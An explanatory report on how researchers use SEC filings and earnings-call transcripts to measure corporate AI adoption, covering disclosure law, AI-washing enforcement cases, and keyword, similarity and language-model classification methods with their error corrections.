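# Corporate filings as evidence of AI adoption and competitive pressure

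## What companies say about AI, where they say it, and what the law requires

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must file regular reports on their business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. Most also hold a call with investors every quarter. Researchers, central banks and journalists now search the reports and call transcripts of thousands of companies for terms related to artificial intelligence (AI), and take the counts as a sign of how fast companies are adopting the technology. In *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Cao, Liu and colleagues found that the share of US public companies disclosing something about AI in their annual reports rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023.

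The meaning of such a rise depends on what the companies said about AI and why. A grocery chain might report that AI software already forecasts how much milk each store will sell. It might announce a plan to try such software next year, or warn shareholders that a rival with better software could take its customers. Its chief executive might also tell analysts that the chain is embracing AI, mainly to show that it is keeping up. Each of these passages is an AI mention, meaning a passage that contains an AI-related term, whatever the company says in it. A simple word search counts all four alike, though only the first reports AI adoption, which is the actual use of AI in a company's products or operations.

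### The documents and who writes them

The 10-K, the audited annual report, is the most detailed of the regular reports. Finance and legal staff draft it, usually starting from last year's text, and outside lawyers check it. The chief executive and chief financial officer then personally certify it, and a majority of the directors sign it. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements but not the paragraphs about AI. Cao and colleagues found that those paragraphs appear mostly in three sections. The business section (Item 1) describes what the company sells and how it operates. The risk factors (Item 1A) list what could harm it. In management's discussion and analysis (Item 7), executives explain the year's results and may attribute a saving or a cost to AI.

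The 10-Q is a shorter quarterly update without a full audit, and it may become rarer. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs a year with one semiannual report on a new Form 10-S, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton professors criticized it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Anyone tracking quarterly AI mentions would lose data from each company that switched.

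Between these reports, companies must file an 8-K within four business days of a significant event. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require an 8-K; for others, the company decides whether the event is important enough to report. Companies seem to favor good news when they have this choice. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 8-Ks on AI and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive.

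A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files an S-1, a registration statement that includes the prospectus for buyers. The company writes it with the banks selling the shares and lawyers for both sides, and SEC staff send questions before the sale can go ahead. The S-1 is often the first detailed public account of the business.

No rule requires companies to hold earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Executives and investor-relations staff script the prepared remarks. Analysts choose the subjects in the question session, so an executive may talk about AI there only because an analyst asked.

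### Liability, safe harbors and warnings

No SEC rule specifically requires companies to report on AI, which is why Cao and colleagues call such disclosure voluntary. In December 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, rebuffed a proposal for AI-specific reporting, saying that companies must already report AI where it is material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. By that standard, a bank whose staff draft letters with a chatbot may have nothing to report. The absence of AI from a company's 10-K is therefore weak evidence that the company does not use it.

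A company can be liable for what it does say. Under the main antifraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in any medium if they can show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. If the material misstatement is in an S-1, they can sue the company without proving intent. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague optimism, since no reasonable investor relies on it, so an executive risks much less by saying that the company is excited about AI than by saying that AI handles 40% of customer calls.

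In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that shields forward-looking statements from private suits if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome differ. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact or initial public offerings, and it does not restrict suits by the SEC. On an earnings call, executives can claim the protection by referring listeners to written warnings, usually the risk factors in the 10-K. Announcing a plan to use AI is therefore legally safer than claiming to use it already.

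Fear of lawsuits helps explain why risk factors multiply. SEC rules have required them in annual reports since 2005, and the current rule, Item 105, discourages risks that could apply to any company, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Companies include many such risks anyway. In comments to the SEC, described in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), companies and industry groups said the sections had ballooned because they curb opportunistic lawsuits, not because shareholders find them useful. Gaps in risk factors have also long given the SEC and private plaintiffs grounds for action, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). SEC Chair Atkins has floated a further safe harbor for companies that leave out generic risks. If the SEC adopts one, AI mentions in risk factors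 could fall without any change in how companies use AI.

The usual argument for trusting a 10-K over an earnings call is that lawyers vet the 10-K, officers certify it, and SEC staff review it, while an executive answering a question live has none of those checks and wants the share price to rise. Antifraud law covers both, so the difference is in how carefully the statements are made. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* lists earnings calls among the public statements that companies should watch. The argument is also much stronger for the business section of a 10-K than for the risk factors. A company has almost nothing to lose by writing that AI may disrupt its industry, and the warning protects it if the disruption comes, so it has reason to include one whether or not it uses AI or has studied the threat.

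### Enforcement and shareholder suits

Some false claims get into filings despite legal vetting. Claiming more AI activity than a company has is called AI washing, and the SEC brought its first cases over it in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed, in SEC filings and elsewhere, that its AI learned from client data to pick investments, but the SEC (2024) found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's enforcement director also warned public companies to take care when making claims about AI adoption.

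In January 2025 the SEC also acted against a public company, Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a product that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC (2025), Presto made misleading claims about the product in its filings and public statements from November 2021 to May 2023. At first it did not disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition in every unit it had deployed. Restaurants really were using AI in this period, but Presto misled investors about whose it was. Later Presto installed its own version and said this eliminated human order-taking, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. A researcher who relied on that claim would have recorded automation that mostly did not exist. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's finances as well as its cooperation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement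 in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025).

Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges against individuals. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the case of Kubient, an advertising-technology company whose former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Kubient's offering documents said its AI fraud detector had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, but the company had analyzed no actual data. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $40 million on the claim that AI completed purchases without human help. The government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and both cases against him were still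 at an early stage by mid-2026. If they reach a verdict, they will be the first AI-washing cases tested at trial, because earlier defendants settled or pleaded guilty.

The SEC also questions companies about their AI disclosures before bringing any charges. Donohue (2026), a securities lawyer, describes its staff doing this in 2025 through comments on companies' filings. The staff had said in June 2024 that they would look at whether companies described AI uses as planned or underway and had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on October 30, 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Reuters did not name any company under examination.

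Private suits are more numerous. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts seven AI-related shareholder class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 suits made up 13% of that half-year's total, excluding merger suits, and accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in defendants' market value around the end of the periods at issue. Neither a suit nor a fall in the share price proves that anyone lied. Twelve of the 15 suits in 2026 concerned only the development of AI, data centers or hardware, and two concerned only a company's use of AI. Roughly 5,100 companies trade on the two main US exchanges, so a retailer or insurer that exaggerates its use of AI runs a small risk of a suit, and counts of AI adoption consist mostly of statements by companies like these.

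### Adoption, investment and exposure

The term "AI adoption" is often used for three different quantities, which can diverge. Adoption in the strict sense is a company's use of AI, and the spread of that use across companies over time is called AI diffusion. Investment is what a company spends to build or acquire AI. Researchers often measure it by the AI-skilled staff share, which is the share of employees whose jobs require AI skills. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change the work of a company's employees, and researchers estimate it from the company's mix of occupations. A call-center company is highly exposed once a capable voice model exists, even if the company has bought no AI. A shop that subscribes to an AI bookkeeping service has adopted AI, even if it has no AI staff. Executives' comments can reflect any of the three, and a warning that AI threatens the business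 is closest to exposure.

The few companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, need separate treatment. When Microsoft or Alphabet discusses AI in a 10-K, it is largely describing products for sale, and there is little doubt that it has adopted AI. Its filings are mainly useful for what it reports about its spending, its rivals and safety. Strauss and colleagues pointed out in October 2025 that disclosure rules for public companies did not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private. A private developer becomes subject to these rules when it files an S-1 and sells shares.

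### Validating a measure

A count of AI mentions becomes evidence of adoption only once somebody has validated it, which means checking that it agrees with independent measures of the same thing. The check has two stages. One concerns reading: does the search find the passages that a careful person would pick out? Precision is the share of flagged passages that are correct, and recall is the share of correct passages that the search flags. Suppose 20 of 100 companies report using AI in their 10-Ks, and a search flags 25 companies, 15 of them rightly. Precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. The true share follows from the measured one:

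true share = measured share × precision ÷ recall

Here that gives 25% × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 20%. The formula matters most for trends. If the measured share doubles from 10% to 20% while precision drops from 80% to 50% and recall stays at 80%, the true share rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Precision might drop like this because more companies have added generic warnings about AI.

Cao and colleagues compared their keyword list with human readings of 700 annual reports and kept adding terms until accuracy reached 99%. They define accuracy as the share of reports flagged by the list that human readers also judged to be about AI. This is precision, so a high value does not rule out missed reports. The figure also covers only whether a report discusses AI, which is much easier to judge correctly than whether the company uses it. They then had a language model judge the text around each keyword, partly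 because a term like "data mining" often has nothing to do with AI.

The other stage is to check whether companies that score high on the measure really use more AI. Agreement between a company's 10-K and its earnings calls is weak evidence of this, because the same executives are responsible for both and have the same reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Records that companies did not write for investors, such as payments to AI suppliers or the skills of their employees, are better evidence. Cao and colleagues found that companies with a larger share of AI-skilled staff were more likely to discuss AI in their 10-Ks. That supports the measure as a sign of investment in AI, but it is weaker evidence about the many companies that buy AI ready-made, because their use of it need not show up in their hiring.

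## How AI mentions are turned into a measure of adoption

To estimate what share of companies use AI, researchers need a score for each company in each year, called a firm-year score. It might be a yes or no, a count or a grade. To produce it from filings, researchers must decide which text to keep, how to interpret it and how to combine the results. Different decisions can lead to very different adoption rates from the same documents.

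### From filing to firm-year score

Researchers first extract the text of the filings and find the small part that concerns AI. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, processed 33,064 annual, quarterly and current reports from companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point between 2017 and 2025. A search for AI terms in the reports' roughly 22.9 million sentences found 26,420 passages, or about one for every 870 sentences. Researchers narrow the text this way even when a language model will read it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that an annual report (10-K) can approach a million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A model given the whole document may miss the few relevant paragraphs or generate false information.

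The passage kept around an AI term should be long enough to show who is doing what. Liu (2023), in *Measuring the Economic Impact of AI through Forward-Looking Firm Communications*, kept only the sentence containing the term. Karasan also kept the sentence on either side. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) kept two paragraphs on either side in *The AI Risk Observatory*, a study of 9,821 annual reports of UK-listed companies. A longer passage helps when a company names a tool in one sentence and says in the next that it is only a trial, but it also raises the risk of connecting the term with an unrelated claim nearby.

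After classifying the passages, the researcher has to combine them into one value per company. The most common rule requires only one passage. Liu counts a company for a given year if a single filing contains a single mention. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of earnings calls by about 15,000 companies, counts a call as showing adoption if any segment does. Under this rule, one misread passage can decide a company's result. Karasan compared it with a stricter rule that requires passages in at least two separate filings. Among the company-years from 2023 to 2025 that had any AI passage, a language model found at least one report of current use in 38%, but only 12% had such reports in two or more filings. The stricter rule guards against a single mistake, but it excludes companies that describe their AI only in the annual 10-K.

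Many companies copy paragraphs from one filing to the next, so a sentence about one chatbot that appears in a 10-K and three 10-Qs can look like four pieces of evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links each passage to every filing that contains it, which lets researchers separate new statements from old ones.

The last step is to normalize, which means adjusting for how much text a company files. Karasan reports passages per 100 filings; another option is mentions per 10,000 words. Jaworski and Sutton cite evidence that US 10-Ks have grown longer and more repetitive, so a raw count could rise even if companies were no more interested in AI. But dividing by length also lowers the AI score of a company that simply adds ten pages about a lawsuit. Yes-or-no scores usually aren't adjusted, although a listed term is more likely to appear in a longer report.

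The measured adoption rate can also depend on whether documents or companies are counted. Jaworski and Sutton's 2025 data contain 1,561 documents from 884 companies, because some companies file the same report in several formats. The choice made little difference that year, when 45.2% of documents and 46.7% of companies disclosed adoption.

### Keyword lists

The simplest way to classify a passage is to check whether it contains a listed term. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* searches each 10-K for ten terms and counts any match as AI disclosure. This is reasonable because the claim is only that the company mentioned AI. Liu applies much the same rule with two terms, "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". The share of companies with a mention rose from under 10% in 2016 to over 30% in 2022. Liu presents this as rapid growth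 in AI adoption, but a keyword search cannot establish that companies adopted AI.

Keyword lists differ considerably in what they include. *Whose Risks Count?* includes terms for systems that companies often mention without calling them AI, such as chatbots, facial recognition and robotaxis. Jaworski and Sutton leave out "data analytics", "digital transformation" and "automation" unless a more specific term is present. Yu and colleagues found that most paragraphs about AI contain "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "AI" or "ML", so a longer list adds little. But abbreviations are the terms most likely to mean something else. ML can stand for megaliters in a water company's report, and an LLM can be a law degree.

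A keyword search for AI can return many passages that do not report adoption. Jaworski and Sutton had 474 passages from their search labeled by hand. In 165 of them, the search term did not refer to AI. Only 147, or 31%, reported that the company had adopted AI. Most of the others discussed AI in general terms or as a risk.

The vocabulary for AI also changes. A list of search terms written in 2017 would have missed "ChatGPT", while one written today might miss older names for similar technology. If a researcher keeps adding terms, some of the measured growth may come from the additions. Karasan tested this by removing the newer terms, such as "generative AI" and "large language model", from the search. The number of passages from 2023 to 2025 fell by only 5%, from 19,702 to 18,703, because most passages with a new term also contained an old one. The test could not show whether the list had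 missed earlier wording, which would understate the starting level and so overstate growth.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates the effect of generative AI on the profits of US banks, and its estimate depends on a keyword rule. It counts a bank as an adopter once any term on a list appears in a filing. The list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation", "algorithmic trading" and "robo-advisor", which banks were discussing well before ChatGPT existed, and "Claude", which is a person's name as well as Anthropic's model. The rule counts a bank as an adopter if it warns about criminals using ChatGPT, and as a non-adopter if its staff use a chatbot every day but its filings never mention it.

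Of the 126 banks with complete data, 41 used a listed term in at least one quarter, and the other 85 served as the comparison group. Kikuchi concludes that adoption lowered return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. The average return in the data is 10.8%, so this would be a loss of about two-fifths. The statistical method gives more weight to comparison banks whose earlier profits resembled those of the adopters, but weighting cannot correct for banks that were mislabeled. Random mislabeling would tend to shrink the estimate, but these errors are probably not random. A bank under pressure to cut costs may well write more about digital transformation, and the same pressure may be lowering its profits.

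In a separate analysis of whether one bank's adoption affects others, Kikuchi applies the label quarter by quarter. A bank that mentions AI in one 10-Q but not the next stops counting as an adopter, although few banks would dismantle a working system in three months. Kikuchi's results are better read as describing banks that used certain words than banks that used generative AI.

### Similarity to a reference text

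A similarity measure scores how closely a company's language resembles a reference text about AI, without using a list of terms. The best-known example for earnings calls is the AIR Index, short for AI research and development. Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, built it in *Research in Commotion* (2025) and applied it to 4,589 companies.

The reference text is academic. Soto took the titles and abstracts of the 100 most-cited computer science papers from each year between 2001 and 2024. A small language model converts each abstract into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for each response that a company gives on its call. Soto then averages the vectors of the papers from the three years before the call and computes the cosine similarity between that average and each response. Cosine similarity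 measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for exactly the same direction. The company's score for the quarter is the average over all R responses in the call:

AIR Index = (sum of the cosine similarities between each response and the average research paper) ÷ R

Because the reference papers change every year, the measure keeps up with new vocabulary. One high-scoring response, from Nvidia in 2019, discusses BERT and GPT-2, language models that were then only a few months old. To check that the index was not just picking up fashionable phrases, Soto also counted how often each company said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The index was associated with growth in companies' market value relative to their assets, but the phrase count was not. This suggests that the index captures more than mentions of AI, though investors' enthusiasm does not prove that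 a company uses it.

The index's weakness is that a company's filing can sound like research even if the company doesn't use AI. Soto links the rise in the index between 2013 and 2015 partly to companies in fields such as biology and chemicals. One of them, Merrimack Pharmaceuticals, described a "big data approach" to cancer biology that combined engineering and computing and may or may not have involved AI. Soto also acknowledges that the index may mistake advances in other areas of computer science for AI, such as cryptography and hardware design, but argues that these are not the most common topics among the papers.

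By design, the AIR Index is closer to a measure of inventing AI than of using it. A retailer that says its chatbot now answers most customer questions might well score lower than a company describing a research plan in technical language. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, distinguishes data on inventing AI from data on using it, and warns that they can lead to different conclusions.

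The scores also depend on the reference text. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, compared companies' reports, calls and press releases with a single book, a 2023 Harvard Business Review collection on AI. Companies score high on that measure by using management language and on Soto's by using research language. Soto's moving window complicates trends, because a company's score would change with the papers even if it gave exactly the same answers every year.

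### Classification by language model

Language models can sort passages by their content, including whose AI they describe and whether it is already in use. In an early example, Liu asked GPT-3.5 to label each sentence for the direction, size, topic and timing of AI's impact and for how actively the company was pursuing it. But it is easy to mistake an intention for use. The sample answer in Liu's instructions labels the timing as current for a company that sees an "opportunity to offer" fraud detection with machine learning. The company may already have been selling the product, but the sentence mentions only an opportunity.

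Later schemes define use more strictly. Karasan sorts passages into five statuses: operational, pilot or trial, planned, general or irrelevant, and uncertain. An operational passage must identify the company or one of its units as the actor, name an AI technology and its application, and state that the technology is in use or fully implemented. A product launch alone does not qualify, nor does a customer's use of AI. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, classifies each passage three times, and the passage counts as operational only if at least two runs give it that label and cite overlapping text as support.

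The strict rules cause Karasan's model to miss cases. Against passages labeled by hand, it had a precision of 80.6% and a recall of 56.6%. Jaworski and Sutton's classifier, which uses Gemini 3 Flash, misses few cases of adoption but flags many passages wrongly, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 97%. It keeps any label to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.2, and this low threshold probably explains part of the difference. If a set of filings contained 100 passages that report use, Karasan's model would flag about 70 passages at these rates, 57 of them correctly. Jaworski and Sutton's would flag about 170, 97 of them correctly. The second count would be more than twice the first, although both are meant to measure nearly the same thing. Because of such errors, Karasan uses the hand-labeled sample to correct the model's raw count.

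The human labels also contain errors. One person labeled Jaworski and Sutton's passages and then reviewed every case in which the classifier disagreed. Nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncorrected and the published rates may overstate the classifier's accuracy. An AI-assisted review of the first 200 passages in Karasan's sample changed at least one of the human annotator's labels in 68 of them, although some of those labels concerned details other than whether AI was in use. Karasan also used the labeled passages to refine the instructions to the model, so the model's precision and recall are likely to be lower on new text.

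*Organizational Technology Ladders* deliberately favors precision, so it may miss some adoption but avoids counting general talk about a technology as adoption. Yu and colleagues ask a model to grade all the AI paragraphs in a company's 10-K together, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Some companies already draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives do not want to highlight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). If this becomes common, error rates measured on older filings will be a poor guide to error rates on newer ones.

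Karasan, Yu and colleagues, and Jaworski and Sutton all run a keyword search first and give the model only the text it finds, so a better model cannot recover what the search missed. Karasan checked the search by planting test sentences. This showed that the search retrieves the listed terms, but it did not measure how much relevant text the search misses. No method can find AI use that a company has not disclosed, so Karasan does not count a filing without AI passages as evidence that the company has no AI.

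### The three-state indicator

*What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) sorts disclosures into three states according to what they establish about the company's own AI. A1 is a substantiated claim, such as a description of a working system. A2 is a weak claim, such as a tentative plan. A3 means the text makes no valid claim about the company's own AI, perhaps because it concerns another organization or the term is an unrelated acronym. Of the 185,551 classified documents, 138,606 fall within the periods between 2015 and 2025 when the 6,934 US companies in the analysis were publicly listed.

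Human readers who checked a sample found that 49.3% of the keyword hits were substantiated claims by the company itself, compared with 94.0% of the documents that the full scheme classed as A1. The share of companies with a keyword hit exceeded the share in A1 by a median of 21.3 percentage points. If a search flagged half of all companies in a given year, a gap of that size would mean that fewer than 29% had a substantiated claim. The 94.0% figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many substantiated claims the scheme missed.

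In the early years, most of the errors behind the gap came from unrelated acronyms and similar accidents of wording. Later, most came from passages that were about AI but concerned competitors, regulators or the wider economy. Researchers can remove many acronym errors by editing the list, but they can't use it to determine whose AI a sentence describes. The change also makes trends hard to correct, because a precision rate measured on filings from 2016 does not hold for filings from 2025.

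Weak claims (A2), such as an announced plan, are associated with later substantiated claims (A1), such as a report of a working system. But 77.0% of the companies that reached A1 had made no earlier A2 claim. Some of them may have adopted AI before they were first listed, or waited to mention it until they had a working system. Either way, a researcher who waits for companies to announce plans will miss most of those that go on to report use, and the lack of an announced plan is weak evidence that a company will not adopt AI.

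Companies' earlier claims about their own AI were associated with their later AI patents, while keyword counts had no detectable association. The three-state measure also fitted the data better for the companies used to build the statistical model, but it did not improve predictions for other companies. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* concludes that corporate text records disclosed evidence of technological activity, not adoption itself. Balabanov's *Talk or Deployment?*, an August 2026 working paper on the limits of text-based adoption measures, similarly separates deployment from content about intentions, risk and governance, as Karasan describes it.

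### Six sentences scored two ways

The difference between the methods is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose the keyword list is "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning", "ML", "large language model" and "LLM", and a regional bank's 40,000-word 10-K contains the six invented sentences below.

| Sentence | Keyword hit | State |
|---|---|---|
| Our machine learning system screens every card payment and stopped $3 million of fraud last year. | Yes | A1 |
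| We plan to test a generative AI assistant in our branches next year. | Yes | A2 |
| Rivals that adopt AI faster than we do may win our customers. | Yes | A3 |
| Regulators may introduce new rules on artificial intelligence. | Yes | A3 |
| Our general counsel holds an LLM in banking law. | Yes | A3 |
| Our software reads scanned loan documents and completes the application form without staff. | No | Never classified |

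The keyword count is five, or 1.25 mentions per 10,000 words. The three-state scheme counts one substantiated claim, or 0.25 per 10,000 words. Only one of the five keyword hits describes actual use, so the keyword search has a precision of 20%. The loan software probably uses AI too. If it does, the search found one of two real uses, a recall of 50%. The three-state scheme also misses the loan software if it starts from the same search.

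The two methods agree on the first bank if their results are reduced to yes or no. Its filing has a keyword hit, and it also has an A1 claim if each filing is assigned the strongest state among its sentences. The methods disagree about a second bank, whose 10-K contains only the sentences about rivals, regulators and the general counsel. The keyword rule classifies this bank as an adopter, and would do so based on the mention of the law degree alone. The three-state scheme puts it in A3.

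The first bank's score can also change when its technology does not. Suppose the next year's 10-K drops the sentence about its fraud system, because the system has become routine, and grows to 50,000 words. The keyword rate falls from 1.25 to 0.8 mentions per 10,000 words, and the bank still counts as an adopter. The three-state scheme moves it from A1 to A2, as though it had gone back to planning, even though the fraud system and the loan software are both still running.

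## What the growth in AI mentions since 2022 consists of

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large US companies have written far more about AI in their filings, but most of the added text does not report AI in use. Karasan found that AI passages in the filings of S&P 500 companies rose from 29.31 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 185.38 in 2023–2025, a 6.3-fold increase. Passages reporting current use rose 3.3-fold, from 7.55 to 24.94 per 100 filings. The operational share, meaning the share of AI passages that report AI the company already uses, therefore fell from 25.76% to 13.45%.

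### Dilution and displacement

A falling operational share can have two causes, which Karasan calls displacement and dilution. In displacement, companies write fewer reports of use per filing and other talk about AI takes their place, while in dilution they write more reports of use but other talk about AI grows faster. If companies were talking about AI instead of adopting it, we would expect displacement. Karasan found dilution, since reports of use more than tripled. Not all of these reports are necessarily true. Presto's misleading claims about its drive-through system, for example, would have counted as reports of use.

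The number of passages on current use per 100 filings is the product of two quantities:

passages on use = AI passages × operational share

If the operational share had stayed at 25.76%, about 48 of the later period's 185.38 passages would have been on current use. The actual number was about 25, so assuming that reported use had grown in step with AI mentions would give an estimate almost twice too high. Karasan also splits the increase in passages on current use into two parts. With the share held at its average over the two periods, the extra text alone would have added 30.60 such passages per 100 filings. The fall in the share reduced that by 13.21, leaving the actual increase of 17.39.

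The share of AI passages on current use fell by 13.39 percentage points even when Karasan compared passages from the same sector and filing type, so changes in the mix of sectors and filing types explain almost none of the fall. The fall is also clear in annual reports alone. The average 10-K contained 1.2 AI passages in the earlier period and 8.4 in the later one, while passages on current use rose from 0.3 to 1.3.

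The two kinds of text did not grow at the same time. From 2022 to 2023, AI passages rose from 44.29 to 71.24 per 100 filings, but passages on use stayed flat, at 8.87 and then 8.76. Passages on use then rose to 25.25 in 2024 and 39.26 in 2025. Part of the delay may come from how filings are dated, because Karasan uses the submission date, and a 10-K submitted in February 2023 mostly describes 2022. The operational share had also started to fall before ChatGPT could have had much effect. It was about 30% in 2019–2021, and the 2022 figures imply about 20%. From 2023 to 2025 it stayed between 12% and 14%. These yearly figures are less reliable than the comparison of the two periods, because they depend more on the language model's labels.

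The pattern also appears when Karasan counts companies instead of passages, although this check uses the model's uncorrected labels. Among companies with any AI passage in a given year, the share with at least one on current use fell from 50.51% in the earlier period to 37.95% in the later one. The average number of companies with a current-use passage still rose, from about 66 a year to about 124.

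### What the added text is about

The table combines Karasan's shares for each status with the total number of passages per 100 filings.

| Status of the passage | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 7.55 | 24.94 | 11% |
| Plan | 2.06 | 11.07 | 6% |
| Pilot or trial | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0% |
| General or uncertain | 19.45 | 149.38 | 83% |
| All AI passages | 29.31 | 185.38 | 100% |

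About 89% of the net increase falls outside current use, and nearly all of that is general or uncertain text. Companies wrote more often about their plans, but plans did not grow as a share of AI passages. Their share was 7.04% in the earlier period and 5.97% in the later one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Pilots were rare in both periods. Little of the new text therefore describes announced projects that could lead to reports of use a year or two later.

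Karasan does not break down the general category, which under the coding rules includes standard risk warnings, comments on the market, AI used by customers or competitors, and demand for a product. A Financial Times analysis of S&P 500 filings, republished as The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025), found that more than half of the companies cited AI as a cybersecurity risk in 2024. The next most common concern was that their own AI projects would fail, and 174 annual reports raised legal or regulatory worries. PepsiCo, for example, warned that its use of AI could lead to infringement claims.

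Some of the general text reports real effects of AI on a business. Caterpillar wrote that its energy business was benefiting from the construction of data centers, and the copper producer Freeport-McMoRan expected data centers and AI to support the price of copper. Under Karasan's rules, neither statement would count as current use, because neither company is describing its own AI. Both statements are still useful to an investor, so the low operational share doesn't measure how much of the AI text is empty talk.

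### The audit correction

These figures depend on a correction for the language model's mistakes. The model labeled 3,049 of the 26,279 AI passages (11.60%) as current use. Karasan had decided in advance to use the model's labels uncorrected only if their precision reached 85%. Precision was 80.6%, so Karasan used human labels on 1,000 passages to estimate how many the model had wrongly included and how many it had missed.

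The human labeling had two rounds. The first covered 200 passages from a trial run, chosen to include many that the model had flagged or was likely to have missed. For the second, Karasan sorted the remaining 26,079 passages into 150 groups by the model's label, period, filing type and sector, and drew 800 at random from within the groups. Each of the 800 also represents unlabeled passages in its group, so if the sample includes five passages from a group of 500, each counts for 100.

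Of the 3,049 passages the model flagged, an estimated 590 did not report current use, which leaves 2,459. Of the 23,230 it did not flag, an estimated 1,886 did report current use. The corrected total is therefore 4,345 passages, or 16.53% of all passages. The formula for correcting a measured share gives the same result: 11.60% × 0.806 ÷ 0.566 is about 16.5%. The model was wrong about only 8% of the passages it did not flag, but there were almost eight times as many of these as flagged passages, so it missed more passages than it flagged wrongly.

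The correction raises the operational share, but the share roughly halves either way, from 18.41% to 9.33% by the model's own labels and from 25.76% to 13.45% after correction. Removing the newer search terms, such as "generative AI", makes almost no difference to the size of the fall.

The level is less certain. Karasan gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.03% to 19.03%, but this accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the human labels. Labeling errors could matter a great deal for the missed passages. In 22,703 of the passages outside the first round, none of the model's three runs detected current use, and only 350 of these were in the sample, so each labeled passage represents about 65 passages on average. If the annotator had wrongly labeled ten of them as current use, the total would be about 650 passages, or 2.5 percentage points, too high.

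The paper has a single author, Karasan, and no second person labeled the passages independently, so nobody knows how often two readers would agree. Karasan used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help review the annotations, and the records do not show whether AI also helped with corrections to the 800 passages of the second round. A second set of corrected labels for 300 passages gives an operational share of 15.73% rather than 16.53%, but that set began as a copy of the first, so it is not an independent check.

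Even a perfect correction would measure only what companies disclose, and several passages can describe the same system. The rise from 7.55 to 24.94 is therefore good evidence that large companies report AI use more often, but it does not show how many companies use AI or how many systems they run.

### Expected gains on earnings calls

Mentions of AI grew faster on earnings calls than in company filings. Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* that the number of sentences mentioning AI on calls had risen more than fivefold one year after ChatGPT's release. AI passages per 100 filings rose by only about 60% from 2022 to 2023. More than 30% of the AI sentences on calls were optimistic, 10% were pessimistic, and the rest were neutral. The growth has continued, with "AI" mentioned on 306 S&P 500 calls about the third quarter of 2025 (Butters, 2025, *Highest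 Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*).

Kalyani and Ozkan, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, later looked at whether executives were describing gains they had already made. With Nicholas Sullivan, they analyzed about 490,000 call transcripts from 5,198 US companies between 2000 and 2025 for the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). They first extracted every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. A small open language model, Qwen3-3B, then removed irrelevant cases, such as a "productive meeting", which left about 911,000 sentences. For each one, the model recorded whether the speaker was talking about AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change was in the past, present or future.

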